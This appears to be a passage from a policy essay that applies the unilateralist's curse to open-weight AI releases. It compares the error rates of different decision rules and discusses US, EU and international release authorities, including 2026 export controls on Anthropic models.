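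In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had overtaken Anthropic's most advanced model, Claude Fable 5, on a widely watched coding leaderboard. Moonshot says that K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, according to CBS News. A developer that repeated OpenAI's second question now would compare its model with K3 instead of K2, so it could publish a much more capable model and still truthfully report a small marginal risk.

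Commercial rivalry has the same effect. The Manhattan Institute wants American developers to regularly publish open models strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, with each model first passing an independent risk evaluation. If that evaluation measured risk against the best Chinese model, each stronger Chinese release would raise both the performance American developers had to beat and the level of risk considered acceptable.

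Small steps can add up to a large harm. Suppose a capability would be worth −1 if it arrived all at once, but instead it arrives in five releases worth −0.2 each, and developers judge each release only against the one before. If their errors are as large as they would be for the single release, there is a 93.5% chance that at least one of five developers will take any given step. The chance that all five steps happen is about 71%, compared with 57.8% for the single large release. The 71% figure would be too high if small steps were easier to judge, but they may not be. Wallace and colleagues found that the uncertainty in some of their scores spanned several percentage points, which made it hard to tell whether two models differed.

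Wallace and colleagues themselves advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could raise capabilities to dangerous levels without any one release standing out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns of minor risks accumulating indefinitely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more critical, calling comparisons between a developer's current and previous open releases "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

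A single permissive developer can also lower the standard for its rivals. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had safety policies that referred to competitors' models. Some of these policies allowed a company to weaken its own safeguards if a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones, so the least responsible developer could in effect set the standard for the whole industry. This goes beyond the basic unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer's release also gives the others a reason to change their minds.

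To limit the damage, OpenAI's policy required the company to confirm the rival's position rigorously, announce any change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would slow a decline in standards but not stop it, because the rival could lower the bar by weakening its own safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies may not wait for the rival to act. If companies count the releases they expect from competitors as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

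The obvious remedy is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that most mature safety-critical industries judge the risk that remains after precautions within a stable baseline. AI developers have no shared baseline. Meta, which returned to open releases in 2026 with Muse Glimmer, is having its own board define its models' safety criteria, according to SiliconANGLE.

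A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because a model measured against the technology of 2023 might look dangerous even though an identical one was already public. Withholding it would lose its benefits without making anyone much safer. Reporting both the marginal and the total risk would help, since the marginal risk bears on one developer's choice and the total on whether the whole series of releases has gone too far. But no single developer controls the total, so developers who knew it still wouldn't know which of them ought to stop.

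### The historical record

Bostrom and colleagues raise an awkward objection to their own argument. If people in the past had followed the principle of conformity, it is not at all clear that the world would be better off. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of almost everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access presumably thought that a leak would do no good, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result.

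*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and concludes that in most areas acting alone does far more good than harm. It notes that a 2013 version of the paper on the curse conceded that the principle of conformity might have told Galileo to obey the Church. It adds the examples of Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, Ignaz Semmelweis (the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands) and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The essay argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, including loyalty to friends and fear of punishment, and that a general principle of conformity would only add to them.

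But few of these people were in the situation the model describes. Most of those who did not help Schindler or Tubman had not concluded that rescue would harm the common good. Many were afraid, and others supported the persecution. A hospital that adopted hand-washing could have stopped the next day. Petrov prevented an irreversible step instead of taking one, so his case supports only letting one person stop a disaster.

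Ellsberg's leak is a better example because nobody could take it back. But a commenter on the essay observes that most of those who chose not to leak the papers were involved in the conduct they exposed, so their silence is weak evidence of what was best for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining a vote that includes outsiders, and many members of the public might have voted for the leak. Such a vote would let the principle allow Ellsberg's leak, but it also makes the principle easier to stretch, because a would-be leaker can usually imagine some group that would approve.

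Memory may also be selective. Bostrom and colleagues think lone successes might be less frequent but more extreme than lone failures, and so easier to remember. Nobody has a full list of the times someone acted alone, and no record could include a mistake that left no survivors to report it. "Mostly good" is an impression drawn from famous cases.

The main reply in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" is that the curse could be real even if acting alone has been good on balance. Pressure to conform may once have held people back so strongly that the curse brought them nearer to the right amount of independent action. The paper suggests that this pressure has since weakened in science, which rewards those who publish first. In AI, the pressure depends on who is deciding whether to release a model. An employee who considers leaking weights is strongly deterred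 by the risk of prosecution and the loss of a career. A company that publishes its own model may gain attention, customers and the goodwill of other developers. The paper's defence of dissidents therefore applies much better to a whistleblower than to a company launching a product.

Commenters on the essay disagree about whether modern technology changes the balance. One says that acting alone is good only until an invention could end everything, and that some inventions now could. Another replies that people in every age could have said the same. The reply is a fair warning against treating each new technology as unprecedented, but it does not address the size of the harm. Suppose a harmful release did ten times as much damage as a good one did good, and deciders were no better at recognising it. Five independent deciders would then do better than one only if more than about 96% of the candidates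 were good, instead of 73%. Most lone dissidents in history risked far smaller losses to everyone else, so their record gives little reason to expect that releases of dangerous models would meet the 96% threshold.

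## What a single decider does to harmful and missed releases

The thresholds of 73% and 96% come from comparing five deciders acting freely with one deciding alone. A release authority, meaning one body that must approve every release in a defined class, would replace the five with a single decider. In the model, this prevents most harmful releases but also some good ones. Other rules that bind the same five people prevent more harmful releases and fewer good ones than a single decider does.

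### The tallest decides

Bostrom and colleagues begin with a deliberately silly rule. When several people could each take a step, only the tallest decides whether to take it, and everyone else holds back. If her errors average zero, the group is no longer biased towards acting, so the rule lifts the curse in the paper's sense. But the rule doesn't improve her judgment, and she still makes each kind of mistake 15.9% of the time, like any other single decider.

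Bostrom and colleagues admit that letting the tallest person decide gives no protection against that person's own biases, and that hardly anyone would accept the rule. A government would presumably choose its release authority with more care. But unless the authority judges better than a typical developer, or uses what the developers know, it will allow harmful releases and miss beneficial ones as often as the tallest person would.

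### Five people under five rules

The table gives the chance of each kind of mistake for five people whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | Harmful release made (V = −1) | Good release missed (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| One decider | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| All information pooled | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 57.8% |

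The first and last rows are mirror images, because a single approval is enough to release in one and a single refusal is enough to block in the other.

Under majority rule, a harmful release goes ahead only if at least three of the five overestimate it by more than 1. Writing p for the 15.9% chance that one person does so, the probability is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 3.1%

where 10 and 5 count the ways of choosing which three or which four people are wrong. A majority approves exactly when the middle one of the five estimates is above zero, so one wild estimate does limited damage. If one of the five would approve anything at all, the other four could still stop a harmful release 87.9% of the time.

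When the five pool, they share everything they know and act on their best joint estimate. In this model that is the plain average of their estimates, as Bostrom and colleagues note in the working paper. Averaging five independent errors shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√5, or about 0.45. A release worth −1 is then 2.24 standard deviations below zero, so the average is positive only 1.3% of the time. A vote does slightly worse because it ignores the size of each estimate, so +0.1 counts as much as +2.

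The majority makes fewer harmful releases and misses fewer good ones than the single decider, so the model gives no reason to prefer the single decider, whatever share of the candidates is good. With equal stakes, free action does better than the majority only if more than about 95% of the candidates are good, compared with 73% when the alternative is a single decider.

Much of this advantage depends on independence. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, a majority approves the harmful release 10.6% of the time, compared with 15.9% for the single decider.

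A single judge could also be better than the rest. To match the majority of five independent deciders, its errors would need a standard deviation of about 0.54, roughly half the usual size. A well-staffed body with full access to a model and more time than its developer had might achieve that. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, considers a similar argument about governments, that a society will choose its decision-makers more carefully when a few of them hold great authority. He thinks the gain is limited because candidates learn how to pass the selection, and selection methods change more slowly than the abilities a society needs. Experts in this year's models may well be poor judges of the next ones, so I would not count on an authority keeping its errors at half the usual size.

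### A biased single decider

An authority can also be wrong in a consistent direction because of who it answers to or which tests it trusts. If its estimates run 1.2 too high, it approves the harmful release 57.9% of the time, about as often as five unbiased deciders acting freely. It also misses 1.4% of good releases, whereas the five miss almost none, so replacing them with this authority would achieve nothing. If its estimates run 1 too low, those for a release worth +1 centre on zero, so it blocks half of the good releases but approves only 2.3% of the harmful ones.

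A group can limit the effect of one member's bias. If one of five voters has an upward bias of 1.2 and the others are unbiased, the majority approves the harmful release 7.6% of the time instead of 3.1%, and averaging the five estimates leads to approval 4.5% of the time instead of 1.3%. But if all five have that bias, the majority approves it 64.6% of the time, more often than a single decider with the same bias would. Each voter is then more likely than not to be wrong, so adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

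Those who set up an authority may not know which way it will lean. If it is equally likely to lean 1 too high or 1 too low, it makes each kind of mistake 26.1% of the time on average. A majority of five people with such leanings, each independent of the others, would make each mistake 11.6% of the time. As long as its leaning lasts, the single authority will approve either half of the harmful releases or hardly any, so its actual rate will be far from 26.1%. Sah compares concentrated authority to giving all of one's savings to a single investment manager. Dividing the money among several managers of the same average ability leaves the expected return unchanged but makes very bad results less likely.

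Letting any one of several deciders release can correct for shared pessimism. If five deciders' estimates all run 1 too low and any of them may release, they make 10.9% of the harmful releases and miss only 3.1% of the good ones. A single decider with the same bias misses half of the good releases. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the curse can offset pessimism in this way, but they suspect such cases are rare. Pessimism seems the less likely bias for companies with a commercial reason to publish.

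### One approval or two

The choice between these two kinds of mistake is an old problem in economics. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organizing people who screen projects and sometimes misjudge them. In a "polyarchy", which resembles a market, a project goes ahead if any one screener accepts it. In a "hierarchy", which resembles a bureaucracy, a project must pass one screener and then another.

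Suppose there are two screeners, and each accepts a given project with probability p. If either can accept it, the project gets a second chance after a refusal, so its chance of going ahead is

p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p)

Two deciders each accept a project with probability p, independently of each other. If either can accept it alone, an arrangement called a polyarchy, the chance that it is accepted is 2p − p². If both must accept it, the chance is p². The polyarchy therefore accepts more projects, both good and bad. If each decider misjudges 15.9% of harmful projects and 15.9% of good ones, two deciders who can each release alone will release 29.2% of the harmful projects and miss 2.5% of the good ones. If both must agree, they will release 2.5% of the harmful projects and miss 29.2% of the good ones.

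The two arrangements differ only when the screeners disagree. In an earlier draft, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) therefore reduce the choice to whether projects with mixed reviews are worth accepting on average. Let s be the share of good candidates, G the benefit of a good one and H the harm of a bad one. Let g and h be the chances that one screener accepts a good and a harmful candidate. Letting either screener decide is better if

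s × G × g(1 − g) > (1 − s) × H × h(1 − h)

and requiring both is better if the inequality runs the other way. In the running example a good release and a harmful one are equally likely to get a mixed review, so the review reveals nothing, and the answer depends on the candidates as a whole. If gains and losses are equal, one approval should be enough when more than half of the candidates are good. If a harmful release does ten times as much damage as a good one does good, one approval should be enough only when more than 91% are good.

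Second chances are valuable where mistakes do little harm. Sah's later article mentions Black and Scholes's paper on pricing financial options, which two journals rejected before one of them eventually published it. The paper became a landmark in economics. Nearly every large office-equipment company failed to see a market for photocopying, but Xerox saw one. Sah conjectures that long chains of approval are especially bad for unfamiliar ideas, because screeners reject those too readily. But a poor economics paper or an unwanted copier does little harm to anyone else, so we can infer little from these cases about releases that could do enormous harm.

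These comparisons hold each screener's standards fixed, but people may adjust their standards to the system they work in. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, screeners in a polyarchy set a higher bar because nobody will check the projects they accept and because some of the projects they see have already been rejected elsewhere. With a higher bar, disagreement between deciders can become evidence in favour of release. If two deciders each approve only when their estimate exceeds 0.5, they disagree on 42.7% of good releases and 12.5% of harmful ones, a ratio of more than 3 to 1.

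The adjustment can reverse the ranking. In one example with equal gains and losses and evenly spread errors, Sah and Stiglitz find that the polyarchy does better when *fewer* than half of the projects are good. This is an argument for leaving decisions dispersed, but the firms in their model bear the losses from their own bad projects, which gives them strong reason to be careful. A developer that publishes dangerous weights would bear only a small part of the harm.

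### When one mistake costs far more than the other

Five deciders can require any number of approvals from one to five. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies this range of committee rules and proves that the best number rises as the candidates get worse or as the losses from bad ones grow. Sah (1991) shows that the best choice is the smallest number of approvals at which a project is worth accepting on average.

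Suppose half of the candidates are good. Each approval multiplies the odds that a release is good by 84.1/15.9, or about 5.3, and each refusal divides them by the same amount. A vote of three to two in favour has one more approval than refusals, so the odds that the release is good are 5.3 to 1. The release is worth making unless a harmful release is more than 5.3 times as bad as a missed one. A vote of four to one in favour has three more approvals than refusals, so the odds are 5.3³, or about 149, to 1.

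| Approvals required | Harmful release made | Good release missed | Best if a harmful release is this many times as bad as a missed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% | less than 1/149 |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% | 1/149 to 1/5.3 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1/5.3 to 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% | 5.3 to 149 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% | 149 to about 4,200 |

Letting anyone release is the best of these rules only if missing a good release is at least 149 times as bad as making a harmful one. That seems very implausible for most dangerous models. Requiring unanimity makes sense when a release could be catastrophic, but if a harmful release is more than about 4,200 times as bad as missing a good one, even five approvals would not justify it. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same decision models, likewise concludes that hierarchies and polyarchies are usually inefficient.

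The bands are wide, so choosing a threshold doesn't require a precise ratio, which nobody can measure. People should ask for four approvals out of five whether they think a harmful release is ten or a hundred times as bad as a missed one. But the bands assume independent errors, and with shared tests each further approval would count for less.

Sharing estimates lets the five be cautious while missing fewer good releases. At a ratio of ten, they should release only if the average of their estimates exceeds 0.23. They then make 0.3% of the harmful releases, the same as with four approvals, but miss only 4.3% of the good ones instead of 18.1%. A single decider can also become more cautious, but without better information this means missing many more good releases. At the same ratio, a single decider should require an estimate above 1.15, and would make 1.6% of the harmful releases and miss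 56% of the good ones.

More judges would also help, up to a point. If fifteen independent people voted, a simple majority would approve the harmful release only 0.09% of the time. Sah and Stiglitz observe that an organisation with enough evaluators could avoid mistakes almost entirely if evaluation cost nothing. Evaluation does cost something, but assessing releases in sequence can reduce the expense. If five people must all agree, they can assess a release one after another and stop at the first refusal. A harmful release then needs about 1.2 assessments on average instead of five. A good release needs about 3.6, and the developer has to wait for each in turn.

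### A common rule without a single judge

Moving from free action to a single decider prevents harmful releases because four people lose the power to act alone. Moving from the single decider to a majority prevents more of them because the group starts to use the judgement of those four people. Only the first change requires taking power away from anyone, and neither requires giving all of it to one judge. Five developers that bind themselves to a majority vote get the same 3.1% as a regulator that asks all five and follows the majority. (Real votes and panels bring difficulties of their own.)

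The rule has to bind everyone who can release. Suppose the five vote, but one of them will publish whenever its own estimate is above zero, whatever the others decide. The chance of a harmful release rises from 3.1% to 17.0%, slightly more than with a single decider. With two such holdouts it is 29.5%, and deliberation among the other three makes almost no difference.

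## How far a release authority can reach

A release authority would have much the same trouble with holdouts as a vote among developers would, because any developer beyond the authority's legal reach could still release a model on its own. Neither the United States nor the European Union generally requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, although in 2026 the US government came close to requiring it in practice.

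### What an authority would need

Lawmakers would first need to define which models the authority reviews. They can set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can work out before the model is finished. But training methods improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. A threshold based on what a model can do tracks the danger more closely, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to test the model first, and tests can miss abilities.

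The authority would also need notice, with enough time and access to test the model before anyone else gets it. Late notice is less serious for a hosted model, because the developer can still withdraw it, but it is useless for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

A release authority would need the power to refuse a release, backed by penalties large enough to matter to a rich company. Granting it that power may be difficult in the United States, where courts have treated computer code as a form of speech. A law that required a licence to publish model weights would probably face a constitutional challenge whose outcome is hard to predict.

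Power over copies of a model and over foreign developers is the hardest to obtain. Someone who steals a model will not apply for a licence to release it, and a developer abroad may have no reason to apply. A government can act against websites, cloud companies and businesses on its own territory, but anyone who already has a copy of the model can keep using it.

### The export rule of January 2025

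In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that controlled model weights for the first time. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless their weights were public. A company could therefore need a licence to send weights to one customer overseas but not to post them online for anyone to download. The Commerce Department reasoned that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks.

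The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, on the grounds that nobody would have reason to divert them. This made the problem of the moving baseline part of the law, because more closed models would have become exempt with each stronger open model.

In May 2025 the Trump administration moved to rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Even in force, the rule would not have restrained the most optimistic developer, because it did not restrict open-weight releases.

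### Washington becomes a gatekeeper

The administration changed course after Anthropic disclosed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the disclosure pushed the administration into an unprecedented role as "industry gatekeeper".

Government testing began as a voluntary arrangement. On 5 May Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, and developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards so that it could look for national security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had made in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google,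 Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the agreements then covered all five major American developers, though CAISI still had no permanent legal standing.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials wanted stronger oversight, which they compared to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines in the United States. But the order that President Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them.

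The order instead told agencies to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

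If developers cooperate, this gives the government a period of notice before a certain class of models is released. The class is narrow, however. It would not include a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of a more capable model, Mythos 5. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could access either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

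The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick relied on existing export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Trump's order of ten days earlier did not prevent this, because it neither created nor removed any licensing power.

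The directive's legal basis looks shaky. Lawyers at Mayer Brown write in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or the use of a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

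The facts are also in dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

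A senior official gave a different account in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), blaming the company's reaction to the government's concerns. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the danger down. But the government did not publish its evidence with the letter, so outsiders had little to check the company's account against. The government and Anthropic had also fallen out earlier in the year over military uses of Claude, which makes it harder to rule out an abuse of the power.

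On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, after reviewing the security concerns, the department dropped the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

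For eighteen days, the Commerce Department had something close to a release authority's power over two models, but only because both ran on Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, it could not have withdrawn the models three days later. Export regulations also generally don't cover information that is already public, so the legal argument would have been even weaker.

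A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to iTnews. If this is right, the government suspended the model within days of approving it. When a model is hosted, such a reversal leaves customers without access for some weeks, but the government could not have undone its approval of an open-weight model.

In its statement, Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts, but says the June directive did not follow such a process.

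### Voluntary rules with some force behind them

In August, the administration finished a testing framework under which it asks companies to share previews of powerful models before releasing them (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It had still not made the framework public in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

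That label partly fits. A company that saw the government shut off a rival's product in one evening has good reason to treat a voluntary request as more than a request. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another American developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. But this pressure works best on companies that need the US government's goodwill, and a Chinese developer that publishes weights is much less exposed to it.

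The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Six companies have signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set with officials on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for checking that the models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for these controls and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

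These steps may well improve estimates of danger, which would make harmful releases less likely. But none of the six companies needs anyone's permission, so each can still decide on its own to release.

The binding rules in the United States are state laws, and they mostly provide information. Tam's *United States* describes a California law, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to disclose how they manage safety and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Several bills in Congress would add evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none has become law.

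California may be the first state to go beyond requiring disclosure. In November it unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In Washington the obstacle is the president's veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes it needs in the new Senate. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he expects to be very hard to get unless supporters weaken the bill.

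### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is closer to a release law than anything in force in the United States. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 2025. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. Developers of open-weight models above the threshold are not exempt.

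Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate a model and ask the developer to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so one that has notified the Commission can go ahead without waiting for an answer.

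The Act applies to foreign developers that put a model on the European market, and a free download can count as doing so. The Commission could therefore tell a Chinese or American company to stop offering a model in Europe, and the threat of a fine may deter some releases by companies with European revenue. But the Commission could not stop a company from publishing the weights on a server elsewhere. Europeans could still download them from there, and a recall would not delete the copies they already had.

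### When every country has its own authority

If several countries each set up a release authority with full power at home, the country that has the most favourable view of a release will be the most likely to allow it, and the others will also bear the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues generally favour deferring to existing laws where doing so would lift the curse, but they add that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws "would merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations".

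In the running example, one authority with the usual errors approves a release worth −1 in 15.9% of cases. Suppose that two countries have such authorities, that their errors are independent, and that each has a developer asking to publish a comparable model. The chance that at least one approves is

1 − 0.841² = 29.2%

and with three countries it is 40.4%. With five it would be back to 57.8%, the same as for five developers with no authority over them.

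Countries could improve on this by choosing better procedures at home. The table compares authorities that each rely on a single judge with authorities that each follow the majority of their own five independent judges.

| National authorities | Harmful release made, one judge each | Good release missed, one judge each | Harmful release made, panel of five each | Good release missed, panel of five each |
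|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 0.4% | 9.0% | less than 0.01% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 14.6% | less than 0.01% |

Five countries with good panels would approve a harmful release slightly less often than a world authority with a single judge, and would approve almost all good releases. A world authority with a good panel would approve harmful releases even less often, but it may be far harder to create than five national panels.

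The 29.2% figure assumes that the two single-judge authorities err independently. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they run the same tests, the figure falls to 25.5%. The figures also assume that somebody always applies, which may make them too high. If each country had only one developer, which applied only when its own estimate was above zero, both the developer and the authority would have to err. That would happen 2.5% of the time in one country and 5.0% of the time in at least one of two. With several competing developers in each country, an application is much more likely.

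The real world is more lopsided, because some countries with capable developers may have no authority. Suppose three of the five developers are in a country with an authority and two are in a country without one. The authority replaces three deciders with one, which leaves three in total and a 40.4% chance of a harmful release. Even if the authority never made a mistake, or refused everything, there would still be a 29.2% chance that at least one of the two foreign developers released the harmful model.

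### What a national refusal buys

A refusal at home may therefore only delay public access to a capability. The length of the delay depends on how far open models elsewhere trail the closed model whose release the authority refused.

That gap is short, and it varies with what one measures. Hedlin puts it at months. Kimi K3, though weaker overall, overtook Fable 5 on one coding leaderboard within two months of Fable 5's release. For hacking, the best available comparison is between Mythos Preview, which Anthropic disclosed in April, and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published about four months later. GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview, so four months is at best a rough lower limit on the gap in hacking. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models are catching up.

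A delay of a few months can prevent a good deal of harm if defenders use the time. Suppose a release worth −1 does its harm evenly over the next 24 months, and defences will be ready by then no matter when the capability becomes public. A refusal that keeps the capability private for the first six months avoids a quarter of the harm. But if nobody starts work on defences until the capability is public, the 24 months start six months later, and the refusal avoids almost nothing.

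This favours refusal more strongly in cybersecurity than in biology, where a vaccine may take years. Trump's June order required agencies to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches, the sort of work that makes a delay useful. Lutnick's exemption for trusted partners served the same purpose by giving Mythos 5 to American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure while foreign users still had no access.

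The substitute also reduces the loss from refusing a beneficial release. If the release was worth +1 over the same 24 months, and a foreign model supplies the same benefit six months later, the refusal loses a quarter of the benefit. A national decision therefore matters less for both harmful and beneficial releases, though domestic companies may permanently lose customers to whoever publishes first.

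Sometimes no other developer will release a substitute. If the two foreign developers in the example judge independently and without bias, there is a 70.8% chance that both will also withhold a harmful release, in which case the refusal at home prevents it altogether. If commercial pressure makes both overestimate its value by 0.5, that chance falls to 47.8%. A refusal is more likely to last when few others can build the model and those few have little to gain from publishing it.

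Theft could shorten the delay. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. He offers no proof, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025. If such theft is happening, refusing a release would keep a model from the public but not from the Chinese government, which could then decide for itself whether to release it.

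### Proposals for an international authority

The obvious answer to a unilateralist's curse between nations is an authority above them. Political demand for some kind of international control has grown quickly. According to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework able to slow AI development. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Both appeals concern the speed of development more than permission for particular releases.

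Older proposals come closer to a release authority. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The same year, Trager and colleagues proposed an international body to certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries the chips and other inputs needed for AI. This would leave day-to-day regulation to national governments but give them a reason to maintain common standards.

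Nuclear inspection is only a partial model for controlling AI releases. Inspectors can notice missing fuel rods by counting them, but someone can copy a file of model weights and leave the original in place. Training a leading model still takes a great many advanced chips, which inspectors could perhaps count. From that count they would know who was able to build a dangerous model, and they might be able to stop the training, but they would not know what an employee or a thief did with the finished file.

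Trade sanctions have a different weakness because they come after the release. The threat of them can make a government more cautious, but they can't make published weights private again. They also give little protection against a country that would rather lose trade than join the agreement. If one of its developers publishes a dangerous model, the member countries face the risk too.

An agreement need not include every country to be useful, because few have developers able to train a frontier model. The United States and China would be the essential members. Wiblin argues that stronger controls on chip exports would improve the American position if the United States ever wanted an AI treaty with China. That is plausible, since the United States could offer access to chips in return, but tighter controls could also give China more reason to develop its own chips and do without the treaty.

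The members would also have to choose a decision rule. If two national authorities must both approve every release, they will stop nearly all the harmful ones but also block 29.2% of the good ones, as any two screeners with a mutual veto would. If they share their evidence and act on the average of their estimates, they will approve 7.9% of harmful releases and block 7.9% of good ones. Sharing evidence is much better when the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad. But unlike a mutual veto, it would require rival governments to show each other their test results, and the American tests for dangerous cyber abilities are classified.

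## What is at risk when one body holds the decision

An authority that overcame these obstacles, whether it belonged to one country or several, would hold a power worth capturing. The danger would depend on what it could decide, and "centralising" AI can refer to any of three powers. With a veto over releases, the authority could stop a developer from giving outsiders access to a finished model. With the power to license development, it could stop a company from training the model at all. As the sole developer, it would train the most capable models itself, and nobody else would be allowed to compete with it.

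### What the curse supports

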